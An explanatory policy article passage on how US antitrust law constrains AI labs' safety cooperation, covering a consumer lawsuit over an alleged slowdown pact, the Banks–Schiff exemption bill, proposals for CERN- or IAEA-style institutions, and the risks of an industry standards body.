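That Friday, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The consumers cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,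 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Several executives can support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, so the consumers may well lose the lawsuit. But the companies must pay to defend themselves whatever the outcome. The lawsuit may also discourage executives from asking in writing whether a safety meeting needs legal permission.

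Just Security argues for an antitrust exemption mainly because Chinese developers are distilling American models. Each American company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so the companies would catch more by comparing records. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust worries had made its members careful when discussing how to detect distillation and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. The forum's members have still shared some information about distillation, so antitrust law seems to have limited this cooperation without preventing it.

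The same article gives the example of a recent executive order that asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time, but any lab that did so alone would fall behind its competitors, and an agreement between labs to wait longer could be illegal.

People who work with the Law Reform Institute wrote the paper, and the institute advised the sponsors of a bill to create such an exemption, so the paper is not a neutral source. But it is correct that federal guidance would not stop private lawsuits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and a company that asks either agency for an opinion may wait months.

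Most of the independent antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many there were. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has also asked for guidance, arguing that joint standards and safety tests often help competition. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs already have more freedom than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

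OpenAI's view is convincing for warnings, research and shared tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the case law on output limits if the companies intend to agree on when to release their models. Amodei's narrower request, for a waiver covering only certain conversations, fits the law better.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

The main proposal for an exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff. It covers six kinds of risk:

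- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of human oversight or control
- AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers
- break-ins that create one of these dangers or benefit one of the four countries

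A joint test of whether chatbots encourage self-harm would therefore get no protection.

Companies could exchange information, staff, software and computing equipment to deal with the six risks. A company that received such help would need internal controls, such as a clean team, to limit the use of that help for other purposes. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, but they would first have to describe the risk and the planned restriction in writing to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

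The companies would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply. The notice would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so customers might never learn why several products were late. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other motive was insubstantial. That would be hard for a lab that had also saved money by delaying a dangerous model. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a well-meant delay that was likely to increase the overall danger, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

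A one-page summary of the Senate bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal. However, the bill's clause excluding these practices applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreed delays. Companies would still have to show that a delay was purely for safety, which should exclude most abuses, but Congress could easily extend the clause to cover delays too. A similar proposal by Representative Bob Latta, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay. The Senate bill also expressly protects the agreement to delay.

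Google endorsed the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The sponsors' list of supporters does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Schiff and Banks introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026, according to the Senate's official record. The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. In September, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said the proposal was now part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption in that bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Her account suggests that the exemption's place in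 the bill was no longer certain.

The bill also has powerful opponents. The Trump administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The sponsors modelled their bill on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that the law now depends on a temporary extension ending on 11 December, and that banks and utilities want Congress to renew it until 2035. AI labs would hesitate to build a permanent programme on protection that might lapse every few months. The labs also sell their models in Europe, and an American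 exemption would not bind the European Commission.

### A laboratory, an inspectorate or a network

Some researchers would prefer new institutions to new rules for companies. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory where AI researchers would have public money and a shared machine, as physicists do. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a European version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, several times what CERN spends.

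The new laboratory would still need access to the companies' models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues warned that companies might refuse access for commercial or security reasons, and that an international safety project could draw researchers away from the labs with the most advanced models. If the new laboratory trained its own frontier models instead, it would become another competitor and would not restrain the existing ones.

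This is the main reason others prefer an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed one for projects above a certain capability level. Its inspectors could audit systems and test whether developers followed safety standards. Such a body could catch a lab that broke its promises, which a shared laboratory could not.

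AI would be harder to inspect than uranium because someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. The large data centres that train frontier models are easier to find, but inspectors need permission to enter them and can't force anyone to comply. North Korea, for example, expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the world needed both a body like CERN for research and one like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects. A laboratory would help academics who can't afford enough computing power, and inspectors would help companies that don't trust one another. Each would probably take years to negotiate, since governments would have to agree on funding for the laboratory or on inspectors' access to their companies.

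Researchers can form networks much sooner. Since 2018 the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) has linked university groups in many cities without building a central laboratory. ATLAS grew out of similarly informal groups. With little antitrust risk, a network of academics could write tests, repeat published studies and supply reviewers for a body such as SAFA. The network could not make a company open its models, and it would soon run short of computing power.

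### Too weak or too exclusive

Some critics think a standards body run by the companies would be too weak. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, as Stan reported. OpenAI seems to agree in part. Two weeks before the news of SAFA's plans, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

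Others fear that such a body would be strong enough to keep out smaller rivals. Few start-ups could send staff to a dozen committees or pay for a long certification process. SpaceXAI and the smaller developers are already outside the Frontier Model Forum.

A case from the electrical industry shows how companies can misuse a safety association to block a competing product. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 new members to a safety association to stop it from approving plastic pipes. They paid for the recruits to attend the association's annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the largest steel-pipe maker could be liable under antitrust law, even though the association's rules had allowed the recruits to vote.

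SAFA could make this harder by giving users and independent researchers enough votes to block the largest labs. It could also publish its reasons for every standard and charge small developers low fees. SEMATECH charged its members 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million, and small chipmakers complained that they couldn't afford to join a consortium their taxes supported.

Better voting rules won't make SAFA stronger, because its power over labs depends on whether customers demand its certificates. A lab can ignore SAFA's standards if customers ignore the certificates, but if every large customer demands one, SAFA could ruin a competitor by refusing to certify it. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, can use such power because a government agency supervises it, and courts have treated some practices under that supervision as exempt from antitrust law. A private body without such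 supervision would either be too weak to enforce its standards or face antitrust risk.

### What design can handle

The labs could deal with much of the trade-secret problem themselves by using clean teams and running tests on the owner's computers. To keep up with the pace of AI, they could let experts change the tests without reopening the whole agreement. Low fees and balanced voting could help smaller competitors take part. Rivalry over products need not prevent joint research on test environments and monitoring tools, which the labs could start now under existing law.

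To agree to delay a model, the labs need either an exemption that stops private lawsuits or a law that requires the delay. Felstead considers a law the cleaner solution, since a company that obeys a legal order isn't conspiring with anyone. Only legislation can make developers outside the agreement follow the same standard or admit inspectors. The labs would also need a law to stop plaintiffs from using a shared incident report as evidence, because the Banks–Schiff bill covers only antitrust claims.

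Public money is the best remedy where safety work helps people who will never pay a lab for it. Governments could buy computing power for university researchers and pay outside testers, who would then depend less on donations from the companies' staff. This needs no treaty, since a single country could open a testing centre and invite others to join. It could probably do so faster than Congress can change antitrust law. The 2015 cybersecurity law came 20 months after the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidance on the same problem, and AI time horizons would double five times in that period at the current rate.
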